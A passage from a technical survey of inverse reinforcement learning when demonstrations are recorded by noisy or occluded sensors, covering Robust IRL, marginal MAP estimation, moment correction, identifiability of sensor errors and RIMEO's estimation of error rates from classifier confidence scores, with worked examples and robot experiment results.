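The observations do not appear on the right-hand side, so this expression, taken literally, would make them useless for telling trajectories apart. The full algorithm uses the approximation only to fit the weights, and estimates the trajectory with Bayes' rule and the observation model. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't solve the original problem exactly. In 2022 Bogert and colleagues proposed a new program, the principle of uncertain maximum entropy, which they also solve with EM. They used it to extend maximum causal entropy IRL, a version suited to actions with random outcomes, to handle noisy observations.

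**The E-step.** Computing $\hat{\phi}_k$ exactly by the formula above means summing over every trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. The 124-state patrol task described earlier has 496 state-action pairs, so ten steps allow about $10^{27}$ sequences before the dynamics rule any out. Robust IRL uses *Gibbs sampling* instead. It starts with one complete trajectory, picks a single state or action in it at random, and redraws that item while holding the rest fixed. For a state in the middle of the trajectory, the probabilities are

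$$P(s_t \mid \text{everything else}) \propto T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \, \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \, O(o_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Each draw depends only on the neighbouring steps and the current observation, so it takes little computation. The learner repeats the draws many times, keeping a running average of the feature counts, and stops when the averages stabilise.

Sampling one item at a time can be slow when the neighbouring items almost determine its value. If a patroller is in cell 3 and then in cell 5 two steps later, it must have passed through cell 4, so the sampler can't change the middle cell without first changing one of the others. Sampling may also be unnecessary in small tasks. Because each reward feature depends on a single state and action, the learner needs only the probability of each state-action pair at each step. The forward-backward algorithm, a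 standard tool for hidden Markov models, computes these probabilities exactly, in time proportional to the length of the trajectory.

In the M-step, the learner holds the corrected counts fixed and solves the ordinary maximum entropy problem for the weights. It then solves the MDP with the new reward to get a new policy and returns to the E-step. The process ends when the weights stop changing.

### Why a single best guess is not enough

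A simpler method is to decode each observation separately, choosing the state and action most likely to have produced it, and then run ordinary IRL on the result. In the two-option example, the most likely cause of each reading is the option it shows, so decoding leaves the record unchanged, with the better option still at 66 per cent.

Replacing each reading with the single most likely choice distorts the record even when the learner accounts for the demonstrator's habits. Suppose the learner knew that the demonstrator picks the better option 90 per cent of the time. After a "worse option" reading, the chance that the demonstrator had picked the better one would still be 79 per cent. The best guess would therefore be the better option whatever the reading, and the decoded record would show a demonstrator who never chose the worse one. Averaging over both possible choices, weighted by their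 probabilities, gives a total of exactly 90 per cent for the better option.

Separate decoding also ignores the dynamics, so it can put the patroller on the far side of a wall, as in the earlier example. Bayes' rule gives such impossible paths zero probability.

### Listening for a patroller

Shahryari and Doshi tested Robust IRL with two small wheeled robots. The learner hid in a room off a hallway, listened to the patroller, and used a range finder when the patroller came into view. The robots' batteries limited the learner to 30 minutes to learn the patrol and reach a goal without being seen. Shahryari and Doshi compared Robust IRL with separate decoding, which the paper calls the most likely trajectory method, and with setting off after a random wait.

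| Method | Successful runs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Robust IRL | 7 |
| Most likely trajectory | 4 |
| Random wait | 1 |

With only ten runs per method, a gap at least this large in Robust IRL's favour would appear nearly one time in five even if Robust IRL and separate decoding were equally good. The advantage over a random wait is much harder to explain by chance.

Simulations of the same task, and of a drone patrolling a corridor, support the result. Robust IRL had a lower inverse learning error than separate decoding as the noise grew, although it took longer to run. The patrol simulations also tested Robust IRL without the microphone. When the patroller was out of sight, this version treated every state and action as equally likely to have produced the observation. It did worse than the version with the microphone, so even noisy sound was informative.

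### Noise and gaps together

Occlusion can be treated as an extreme case of noise, in which the observation gives no information about the truth. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* develops a full method for records with both occlusion and noise. Suresh and Doshi regarded the gradients in Robust IRL as too hard to compute for larger tasks, and EM as slow and prone to local optima, so they used Bayesian IRL. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing which reward weights are plausible before the learner has any data.

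*Maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimation picks the weights with the highest probability once the data are in. "Marginal" means that the method sums over everything hidden before it picks. Leaving out the observation terms for missing steps, the learner maximises

$$\log P(\theta) + \sum_{m} \log \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta) \prod_{t \text{ visible}} O(o_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The method can leave out the missing steps because the probabilities of all the readings the camera could have taken at those steps sum to one. To keep the calculation manageable, it searches forward from the last visible step before a gap and backward from the first visible step after it, and keeps only the possibilities that both searches reach.

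The learner maximizes this function directly by gradient ascent. To save time, it reuses earlier gradients as long as the same policy remains optimal under the new weights. The prior also helps with small samples. If 100 recorded choices happen to imply a true frequency above 100 per cent, a Gaussian prior keeps the weight finite when it would otherwise grow toward infinity.

Suresh and Doshi used a version of the onion task with 144 states and six reward features. They recorded 12 human demonstrations. An average of four states were hidden in each one because someone had walked in front of the camera. Changing light made the onion detector misclassify some onions, and SA-Net sometimes misidentified the state. Suresh and Doshi estimated the overall error rate at about 30 per cent and based the learner's observation model on that estimate. A Sawyer robot arm then sorted 50 artificial onions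 using the policy from each method.

| Outcome | Marginal MAP | EM with the observation model |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions binned | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions binned | 2 | 10 |
| Good onions kept | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onions kept | 7 | 9 |
| Share of binned onions that were blemished | 92% | 61.5% |
| Share of blemished onions that were binned | 76.7% | 64% |

Marginal MAP also learned more than ten times faster on this task. On a toy problem with a 4-by-4 grid, it was slightly slower than EM but had a lower inverse learning error.

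The counts add up to 30 blemished onions in the marginal MAP test and 25 in the EM test, but this difference explains little of the gap. If half the onions in the marginal MAP test had been blemished, with the same error rates, about 88 per cent of those it binned would have been blemished. A larger limitation is that both methods used the observation model's known error rates. Without an uncorrected learner for comparison, the experiment can't show how much the correction helped. The robot also relied on a camera while sorting, so some of its mistakes may have come from what it saw then rather than from the reward it had learned.

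### Correcting the averages directly

A learner doesn't always have to reconstruct the trajectory. Wang and colleagues correct the averages that enter the optimisation, much as the formula at the start of this section corrects a single frequency. Their method applies when each recorded state and action is the true value plus random noise, $y = x + v$. If the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then

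$$\mathbb{E}[y^2] = \mathbb{E}[x^2] + \sigma^2,$$

and the learner can subtract $\sigma^2$ from the observed average to recover the true one. Averages of higher powers work the same way. Each one equals the true average plus known multiples of lower-order averages, so the learner can solve for them in order, starting with the lowest. This works however large the noise is, provided there is enough data, whereas a sensor that flips half its readings leaves nothing to recover.

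The dynamics provide a second set of equations, because the average next state has to match the average predicted from the current states and actions. The learner combines both sets by weighted least squares. It then searches for cost weights under which the demonstrator's behaviour is as close to optimal as possible. This search is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a local optimum and doesn't need restarts.

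The assumptions are demanding. The noise must be independent of the true state and action and have the same known distribution at every step. The paper suggests calibrating the sensor to find this distribution. The learner must also know the dynamics and the cost features. The demonstrator must be optimal, and the recorded trajectories must reach every part of the state space that matters under the demonstrator's policy. A camera that misses blemishes only at certain angles would break the independence assumption, and its errors are also not additive.

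Wang and colleagues prove that the method is *consistent* under these conditions. As first the number of trajectories and then the degree of the polynomials approximating the cost and value functions increase, the demonstrator's behaviour comes arbitrarily close to optimal under the learned cost. This is a stronger guarantee than the EM methods offer, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the learned weights are the true ones, since several costs can make the same behaviour optimal.

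All the tests were simulations. One set consisted of 100 trials on a linear system, each with 256 short trajectories. The typical error in the two cost weights that the paper reports was about 0.01, with the full set of weights scaled to unit length. The average error was almost zero, as expected if the correction removes the bias. In the heating experiment described earlier, the error eventually stopped falling as trajectories were added, because the polynomial approximation had become the main source of error. Higher-degree polynomials reduced the error further, but only with plenty of data.

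### Reward machines with imperfect detectors

Parac and colleagues also assume known error rates, although their agent learns a reward machine from its own attempts at the task rather than from demonstrations. Each event has its own detector with a known *sensitivity*, the chance of detecting the event when it happens, and a known *specificity*, the chance of reporting nothing when it doesn't.

The agent uses Bayes' rule to turn each detector's output into a probability. In one example, two of the 108 cells in an office grid contain a coffee machine, and the detector is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not a machine is present. When it signals a coffee machine, the probability that one is there is only 65 per cent, because false alarms from the other 106 cells are a little over half as common as true detections. The agent draws several possible event sequences from these probabilities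 and passes them to a logic-based learner, which can leave low-confidence examples unexplained if that gives a simpler reward machine. In tests with several kinds of noise, agents using this method performed about as well as agents given a hand-written reward machine.

The calculation uses the same prior for a coffee machine at every step, based on how common the machines are in the grid. Robust IRL also uses the path so far and the demonstrator's likely intentions. The reward-machine method assumes that the agent knows for certain when an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded. A learner watching someone else often lacks this signal, so it would have to infer success from the same noisy record.

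## Can sensor errors be told apart from the demonstrator's own behaviour?

If the sensor's error rate is unknown, the 66 per cent recorded in the two-option example has more than one explanation. The demonstrator may pick the better option 90 per cent of the time while the sensor errs 30 per cent of the time, or may pick it 66 per cent of the time while the sensor makes no errors. For every error rate from zero to 34 per cent, there is a rate of choosing the better option that makes the record equally probable. Statisticians call this a failure of *identification*, because even unlimited data of this kind would not show which explanation is correct.

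A learner that assumes an error rate $e$ will fit the weight

$$\theta = \ln\frac{0.66 - e}{0.34 - e}.$$

| Assumed error rate | Implied share of the better option | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 76.7% | 1.19 |
| 26% | 83.3% | 1.61 |
| 30% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 32% | 94.4% | 2.83 |
| 34% | 100% | infinite |

If the sensor's true error rate is 30 per cent, a guess of 26 per cent gives a weight of 1.61, while a guess of 34 per cent implies a perfect demonstrator and an infinite weight. Overestimating the noise is therefore more dangerous here, since a learner with an infinite weight would sacrifice anything else for the feature. No demonstrator fits an assumed error rate between 34 and 66 per cent, so a learner that guesses in this range can at least tell that something is wrong. Above 66 per cent, the solutions mirror those below 34 per cent, with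 a demonstrator who avoids the better option and a sensor that is usually wrong. Most methods exclude these solutions by assuming that the sensor is right more often than not.

### What can break the tie

The most direct remedy is calibration, in which someone labels a sample of readings by hand and counts the errors. About 525 labelled readings will usually estimate a 30 per cent error rate to within four points, and it takes about 8,400 to get within one. Taking error rates from a classifier's confidence scores requires less work. The labelled sample also has to resemble the demonstrations. Economists meet a similar problem when people misreport yes-or-no facts in surveys. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (Mondal and Wang, 2024) cites evidence that the rate of misreporting food stamp use ranges from 23 per cent in one American survey to 50 per cent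 in another.

Repeated readings of the same choice can replace labels. Two sensors that each err 30 per cent of the time, independently, will disagree on 42 per cent of choices, whereas perfect sensors never disagree. If each sensor has its own rates of false positives and misses, two sensors supply only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, while three sensors supply seven for seven unknowns. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) reaches a similar threshold for shoppers whose available options the analyst can't see, where three or more choices from the same hidden set are enough to separate the options from the preferences. But using repeated readings this way relies heavily on the sensors' errors being independent. If a blemish faces away from both cameras, both will miss it, and the learner will take their agreement as a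 sign of accuracy.

A learner that knows the dynamics can detect sensor errors that produce impossible movements. If 5 per cent of a patroller's recorded steps pass through walls, at least 2.5 per cent of its recorded positions must be wrong, since one wrong position can make two steps impossible. This limit does not cover misread blemishes, which leave the recorded movements possible.

Mondal and Wang show how a change of circumstances can narrow the range of answers without calibration. Their first approach needs something that alters the true choice but not the sensor's error rates, and it assumes that the rates of false positives and misses add up to no more than one. The false positive rate can't exceed the lowest frequency the sensor records in any circumstance, $q_{\min}$. The miss rate can't exceed one minus the highest, $q_{\max}$. A recorded frequency $q$ therefore implies a true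 frequency $p$ in the range

$$\frac{q - q_{\min}}{1 - q_{\min}} \le p \le \frac{q}{q_{\max}}.$$

Suppose the same sensor records the option as chosen 30 per cent of the time when it is unattractive and 70 per cent of the time when it is very attractive. The recorded rate of 66 per cent then implies a true rate between 51 and 94 per cent. If the sensor is equally likely to misrecord either choice, its error rate is at most 30 per cent and the true rate is between 66 and 90 per cent.

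Their second approach uses a factor that changes the error rates but not the choice, such as the interview style in a survey or the lighting for a camera. If better light raises the recorded frequency from 66 to 82 per cent while the demonstrator behaves as before, and errors are equally likely in both directions, the true frequency must be at least 82 per cent.

The learner can also assume that the demonstrator is rational enough to make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, while the sensor's error rate stays the same. If the difference between the two options triples, a demonstrator with a weight of 2.20 will pick the better one 99.9 per cent of the time, and the faulty sensor will record it 70 per cent of the time. A demonstrator with a weight of 0.66, seen perfectly, would pick it 88 per cent of the time. The learner can tell these two cases apart, but only if the assumption holds, because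 a demonstrator whose hand slips 30 per cent of the time whatever the stakes would look exactly like the faulty sensor.

### When the sequence of readings is enough

The two-option record tells us so little partly because each choice is independent of the last. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) points out that mixtures of unknown distributions generally can't be identified from independent observations, but that structure over time can remove the ambiguity. The standard setting is a *hidden Markov model*, in which a hidden state changes with fixed probabilities and each observation depends only on the current state. In IRL, the hidden state is what the demonstrator actually did, and the observation model is the distribution of observations for each state.

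In *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013) prove that the distribution of three consecutive observations determines both the transition probabilities and the observation model. The result requires that the chain be in its long-run equilibrium and that the learner know the number of hidden states. It also requires that the transition matrix have full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted combination of the others, and that the observation distributions be linearly independent in the same sense. Three observations suffice because each carries information about the middle hidden state and, given that state, the three are independent of one another.

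Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, relax the condition on the observations so that they only have to be distributed differently in every state, but require the chain to be *ergodic*, meaning that it can reach every state from every other and doesn't repeat in a fixed cycle. For $K$ states in equilibrium, their result uses $2K+1$ consecutive observations. Neither theorem identifies the state labels, so the learner could discover that there are two kinds of onion without finding out which kind is blemished.

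In the original two-option example, both rows of the transition matrix are (0.9, 0.1), so the matrix fails the rank condition. Suppose instead that the demonstrator tends to repeat itself. It picks the better option 95 per cent of the time after picking it once, and 45 per cent of the time after picking the worse one, so it still picks the better option 90 per cent of the time overall. With 30 per cent of readings flipped, the correlation between successive readings is 0.032, and between readings two steps apart it is 0.016. In a perfectly observed Markov chain with the same correlation between successive readings, the correlation two steps apart would be $0.032^2$, or about 0.001. Sensor errors can therefore be told apart from the demonstrator's behaviour in principle, but the learner would need about 18,000 readings for the difference between 0.016 and 0.001 to reach two standard errors.

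The rank condition is especially hard to meet in IRL. If the hidden state is a state-action pair, the current pair influences the next one only through the next state, so the rank of the transition matrix can't exceed the number of states. The onion task has 22 states and up to 110 pairs, so a demonstrator who sometimes takes every available action will violate the condition. A counterexample by Alexandrovich and colleagues shows that when two hidden states lead to the same future, different mixtures of their observation distributions can produce exactly the same data. In IRL, this can happen when two actions have identical consequences.

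A demonstrator who always takes the same action in each state avoids this obstacle, and a sensor whose readings depend only on the state can avoid it too. The learner in IRL also usually knows the dynamics, which the theorems don't assume, so the errors may be recoverable even when the theorems' conditions fail. Some sensors don't meet even the weaker condition on the observations. For example, a microphone halfway along a hallway receives the same sound from cells at equal distances on either side.

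### Wrong models of behaviour

A learner that ignores its sensor's errors has, in effect, the wrong model of how behaviour follows from reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study such mistakes in general. They represent the learner's model as a function $f$ from rewards to policies, while the data come from another function $g$. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner infers a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. They measure the distance between $R^*$ and $R_h$ on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order and 1 is the maximum.

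For the usual models of a noisily rational demonstrator, Skalse and Abate find the exact condition for keeping the distance between the learned and true rewards below a threshold. The distorted data must always match what the learner's model would predict for a reward within that threshold of the true one. They also prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a reward distance below 1 just because the recorded policy is close to the true policy, however small the difference between the policies.

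This is because two nearly indifferent demonstrators can behave almost identically yet have rewards that rank the options in opposite orders. One who picks the better option 50.1 per cent of the time has a weight of about +0.004, and one who picks it 49.9 per cent of the time has a weight of about −0.004. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a small sensor error will ruin the reward inferred from a demonstrator with a strong preference.

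This result covers a sensor that identifies states correctly but sometimes misreads actions, provided some reward could explain the distorted record. The record is then a slightly altered policy. But the theorem allows for every small distortion, including reversals of preference that a sensor with equal error rates below 50 per cent wouldn't produce.

Two further theorems concern mistakes about the demonstrator's task, which resemble sensor errors but are distinct from them. They show that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can put the learned reward about 0.5 or more from the true one, a distance at which Skalse and Abate describe the rewards as nearly orthogonal. Sensor noise can cause mistakes about the transition probabilities if the learner estimates them from the same faulty record. Restricting the possible rewards, as hand-made features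 do, might avoid some of these failures, but only if the true reward is still allowed.

A wrong assumption about the demonstrator's randomness is much less harmful than sensor noise. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that this mistake leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. That result doesn't extend to sensor noise, which compresses strong preferences more than weak ones.

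Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner can't recover both a reward and a behavioural model from one dataset by looking for the simplest combination. Their result concerns the demonstrator's irrationality. Sensor errors are easier to deal with in one respect, because someone can test a camera on onions of known quality, but there is no comparable test of what a person wanted.

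### Reasons the learner never recorded

A demonstrator can also seem erratic because it acts on information missing from the record. Economists usually start from this explanation. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard economic model gives each action a *shock*, an extra reward that the person sees and the analyst doesn't. The person always takes the action that is best once the shocks are included. If the shocks follow a Type 1 extreme value distribution, the analyst sees each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the shocks. IRL uses the same form for a demonstrator who makes mistakes, so a good fit to the choice frequencies can't show which explanation is true.

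*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly 25 per cent of the time. If the doctors are experts, every choice was right, and the apparent errors come from the missing blood pressure data.

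Their method assumes that the demonstrators are close to optimal and looks for the smallest amount of missing information that would make them appear so. It gives each trajectory $n$ its own adjustments $z_n$ to a shared reward $\bar r$:

$$r(z_n, x, a) = \bar r(x, a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x, \mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

Here $x$ is the recorded part of the state, and $\kappa$ is a bell-shaped function that limits each adjustment to the area near a point $\mu_k$. The first phase fits the shared reward with every adjustment at zero. The second phase freezes that reward and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size, so they can explain only what the shared reward could not. The average total size of the adjustments serves as the measure of missing information.

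Benac and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation and cancer treatment, and on real intensive care records of treatment for low blood pressure. In the navigation tasks, whether the demonstrator should turn left or right depended on facts that it knew but the learner didn't. The navigation accuracy figures below cover only the areas where those facts mattered.

| Task | Information available to the learner | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
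|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | Position; one fact hidden | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two decisions | Position; one fact hidden | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two decisions | Position; two facts hidden | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer treatment | All features but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer treatment | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
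| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The sizes of the adjustments are more informative than the gains in accuracy. Some gain is inevitable because each trajectory's adjustments are fitted to the same actions they then explain. In intensive care, each patient's stay had up to 120 adjustments available, one for each of four possible actions at each of 30 points. But the size of the adjustments stayed about the same when one hidden fact governed two decisions instead of one, and more than doubled when there were two hidden facts. In intensive care, adding features with little predictive value to the time-only record barely changed their size, from 13.66 to 13.56.

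The method measures how much behaviour is unexplained and attributes all of it to missing information, because it assumes the demonstrator is an expert. Misread actions would also increase the adjustments. It may be possible to partly distinguish missing information from misread actions, since one adjustment can explain many decisions in a trajectory without further adjustments, while scattered misreadings would need many. The experiments didn't test this. The method may also struggle when states have many dimensions, because placing the points $\mu_k$ then takes far more data.

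### A demonstrator with noisy senses

The demonstrator's perceptual errors, unlike the learner's, can show in the demonstrator's movements. For example, a sorter who can't see an onion clearly may lift it closer.

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) uses such behaviour to infer the noise and the cost function together. The method assumes that the learner records the true states correctly but can't see the demonstrator's observations, beliefs or control signals. For each candidate set of parameters, it tracks the range of beliefs the demonstrator could hold, given its movements so far. It then predicts the next movement from those beliefs and compares the prediction with the recorded movement. The learner adjusts the parameters to make the recorded movements as probable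 as possible, using linear approximations to keep the calculation manageable.

In one simulation, a demonstrator has to reach a target but sees its own position more accurately near a light. It goes to the light first, which could mean that it needs to reduce its uncertainty or that it likes being near the light. From 100 trajectories, the method correctly attributed the detour to noisy vision, while a maximum causal entropy method with no model of the demonstrator's senses wrongly inferred a preference for that part of the room.

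Straub and colleagues also simulated 100 sets of parameters for each of four control tasks, with 50 trajectories per set. The median relative error was 11 per cent for arm reaching, 31 for navigation, 12 for a pendulum and 41 for balancing a pole on a cart, compared with 93, 199, 221 and 382 per cent for the comparison method. Each task had only four unknown parameters, and the method was given the form of the dynamics, costs and noise. With more unknowns, several explanations might fit equally well. The method may also fail when the demonstrator's beliefs don't resemble a single bell curve, as when a sorter thinks an onion is either perfect or rotten. It also treats the learner's record of the states as correct, so it would need to be combined with an observation model to handle both kinds of noise.

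### Does any utility function fit?

Before trying to infer a reward, a learner can ask whether the demonstrator is pursuing one at all. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, approaches this through *revealed preference*, an economic theory that tests whether a buyer's choices are consistent. On each occasion $k$ the demonstrator faces prices $\alpha_k$ and buys quantities $\beta_k$ within a fixed budget. Afriat's theorem shows that some utility function that always increases with quantity explains $N$ purchases exactly when there are numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ satisfying

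$$\phi_s - \phi_k - \lambda_k\, \alpha_k^\top(\beta_s - \beta_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } s.$$

The inequalities rule out cycles of preference. Suppose a shopper buys basket X on Monday, although basket Y would have cost 10 cents less. On Tuesday, at different prices, the shopper buys Y, although X would have cost 15 cents less. The two purchases imply opposite preferences, so no such utility function fits both.

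If the record of the quantities is noisy, an apparent contradiction may be a measurement error. Krishnamurthy therefore adds a tolerance $\mathcal{T}$ to the inequalities, replacing the zero on the right with $\lambda_k \mathcal{T}$, and finds the smallest tolerance $\mathcal{T}^*$ that allows a solution. In the shopping example it is 10 cents, the smaller of the two savings. The test compares this with

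$$M = \max_{k \ne s} \alpha_k^\top(\epsilon_k - \epsilon_s),$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the measurement error on occasion $k$. The learner simulates $M$ many times from the known noise distribution. It rejects utility maximization if $M$ exceeds $\mathcal{T}^*$ in no more than a chosen fraction $\gamma$ of the simulations, such as 5 per cent. If the true purchases are consistent, a tolerance of $M$ is always enough to make the noisy ones pass, so $\mathcal{T}^*$ can't be larger than $M$. The chance of wrongly rejecting a consistent demonstrator is therefore at most $\gamma$.

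The guarantee depends on the learner having the right noise distribution. If it overestimates the noise, it will attribute real contradictions to noise, and if it underestimates the noise, it will reject consistent demonstrators. A demonstrator without a utility function may also pass the test because the data contain too few choices that could expose a contradiction. To make this less likely, Krishnamurthy adjusts the prices so that contradictions are easier to detect. In his main application, the "prices" are a drone's manoeuvres and the "purchases" are the responses of a radar tracking it, so the learner can choose what to try next. A robot that only watches someone sort onions can't influence which choices it observes.

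## How can a learner infer its sensor's error rates while it learns the reward?

If demonstrations alone can't separate sensor errors from the demonstrator's choices, the learner needs other evidence about its sensor. A neural network that labels video provides some by giving each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. *RIMEO* (robust incremental IRL with maximum entropy estimation of the observation model) estimates error rates from those scores. Arora and colleagues designed it for cases like onion sorting, where errors depend on obscure details of the hardware and vision software. Once RIMEO has an observation model, it corrects the demonstrations the same way Robust IRL does.

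### Eight numbers instead of 12,100

RIMEO first reduces the number of unknowns. A designer lists the *observation features* $\psi_j$, which are yes-or-no properties of a state and action that the sensor may report rightly or wrongly. The onion task has eight:

- the onion is blemished
- the onion moves with the hand
- the onion started on the table
- the onion is leaving eye level
- the onion moves to the bin
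- the hand moves to the bin
- the onion moves to the table
- the hand moves to the table

Each feature has a reliability $P(\psi_j)$, the probability that the record agrees with the truth about it. RIMEO assumes that the features are independent and multiplies:

$$P\left(\langle s,a\rangle_o \mid \langle s,a\rangle_g\right) \approx \prod_{j\,:\,\text{record agrees}} P(\psi_j) \prod_{j\,:\,\text{record differs}} \left(1 - P(\psi_j)\right).$$

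Suppose the sensor reads three features with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The probability that it misreads only the second is $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.216$, and the probability that it reads all three correctly is 0.504.

The onion task now needs eight reliabilities instead of 12,100 separate probabilities. The learner can also apply what it has learned to states and actions missing from the demonstrations. For example, if the camera often misjudges whether an onion went to the bin, the formula applies that error rate to every state and action.

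### From confidence scores to reliabilities

The learner can't measure the reliabilities directly because it never observes the true states and actions. Instead, it averages the network's confidence scores for each reported state-action pair over every time that pair appears in the record. RIMEO treats this average, $\hat{O}$, as the probability of the observation given the true state and action. It then searches for reliabilities whose products match these averages.

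Many sets of reliabilities may fit, so RIMEO chooses the one with the greatest entropy:

$$\max_{P} \; -\sum_{j} \Big[ P(\psi_j)\log P(\psi_j) + \left(1-P(\psi_j)\right)\log\left(1-P(\psi_j)\right) \Big],$$

subject to the product for each recorded pair and its possible true counterparts being equal to $\hat{O}$.

If two features have to satisfy only $P(\psi_1)P(\psi_2) = 0.49$, this rule assigns 0.7 to each. Reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.5 would fit equally well, but their combined entropy is 0.79, compared with 1.22 for the even split. (These figures use natural logarithms.)

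An even split is a reasonable guess when nothing distinguishes the features, but the real errors may be concentrated in a few of them. Suppose three of the eight onion features have a reliability of 0.7 and the other five are perfect. The sensor then reads all eight correctly 34.3 per cent of the time. Given only that figure, maximum entropy would assign every feature a reliability of about 0.87. The estimated error rate would be about 13 per cent for every feature, when the true rate is 30 per cent for three of them and zero for the rest.

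Further constraints can separate the features. If the learner also knew that the first feature is right and the second wrong 49 per cent of the time, it could add the two probabilities to get 0.98 for the first feature, and then 0.5 for the second. But RIMEO's averages don't provide this kind of information, because $\hat{O}$ depends only on what the network reported and has the same value whatever the truth was. If the learner considers two possible truths that differ in one feature, the constraints require

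$$P(\psi_1)P(\psi_2) = P(\psi_1)\left(1-P(\psi_2)\right),$$

which forces the second reliability to 0.5. The result therefore depends heavily on which possible truths the learner includes.

The constraints can also contradict one another. Under the product formula, the sensor reads every state-action pair correctly with the same probability, the product of all the reliabilities. If the network's average confidence is 0.9 for one pair and 0.6 for another, and the learner includes the pair it read among the candidates for the true pair, no set of reliabilities can match both.

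### The altered objective

The usual way to solve a constrained problem like this is to form a Lagrangian $\mathcal{L}$, which adds each constraint to the entropy with a multiplier. The solution is often a *saddle point*, a maximum in some directions and a minimum in others, and an optimizer that only climbs or only descends can miss it. Arora and colleagues therefore replace the Lagrangian with the size of its gradient,

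$$\mathcal{L}' = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P(\psi_j)}\right)^2 + \sum_{o,g} \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_{o,g}}\right)^2 + \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \lambda_j}\right)^2},$$

where $v$ and $\lambda$ are the multipliers. This quantity is zero at the saddle point and can't be negative, so a standard optimizer can look for it by minimizing.

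The derivative with respect to each multiplier $v$ is the amount by which its constraint fails, so minimizing $\mathcal{L}'$ gives a compromise when the constraints conflict.

The new objective is also zero at some points that don't have the greatest entropy, so reaching zero doesn't guarantee the right answer. With two features and a required product of 0.01, for example, assigning 0.1 to each gives a gradient of zero, even though assigning 0.5 and 0.02 gives higher entropy. Such a low product would be unusual for a working camera.

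### What a confidence score measures

A classifier's score estimates the probability that its label is right, given the image. The observation model needs the probability of that label given the truth, which can be very different. Arora defines the score as the first probability but then interprets it as the second.

The earlier camera misses 3 blemishes in 10. In the batch of 80 blemished onions and 20 good ones, all 56 of its "blemished" labels are right, but only 20 of its 44 "good" labels are. An ideal classifier would score the "blemished" labels at 1 and the "good" labels at 0.45. The observation model instead needs the probability of each label given the onion's true condition, which is 0.7 for a blemished onion labelled "blemished" and 1 for a good onion labelled "good".

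The scores also depend on how many onions in the batch are blemished. With the same camera, if only 20 of the 100 onions are blemished, 80 of the 86 "good" labels are right, so their ideal score rises from 0.45 to 0.93. The two kinds of probability agree in simple symmetrical cases, such as a camera that flips 30 per cent of labels in a batch that is half blemished.

The example assumes that the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that labels with a score of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Suppose the sensor in the two-option example errs 30 per cent of the time but has an average confidence of 0.9. The learner would assume a 10 per cent error rate and fit a weight of 0.85 instead of the true 2.20. Underconfidence can be worse, because overestimating the error rate can make the fitted weight infinite.

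Guo and colleagues also found that dividing a network's raw outputs by a single constant removes much of the overconfidence. But choosing the constant requires labelled examples, which the learner could also use to measure the error rates directly.

### Where the product formula fails

For any given truth, the products would sum to one if each combination of feature values described exactly one possible observation. In both robot tasks, some combinations describe no possible observation and others describe more than one.

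Some combinations of features are impossible, such as an onion moving to the bin and to the table at once. If both of these features have a reliability of 0.7 and the onion went to the bin, the formula assigns a probability of 0.21 to a record in which it went to both. The probabilities of the possible observations then add up to only 0.79, even if the other features are perfectly reliable.

The resulting distortion is fairly small in this case. When the record shows the onion moving to the bin, the formula gives 2.3 times as much weight to that explanation as to the onion going to neither place. If the probabilities were rescaled to sum to one, it would give 2.7 times as much.

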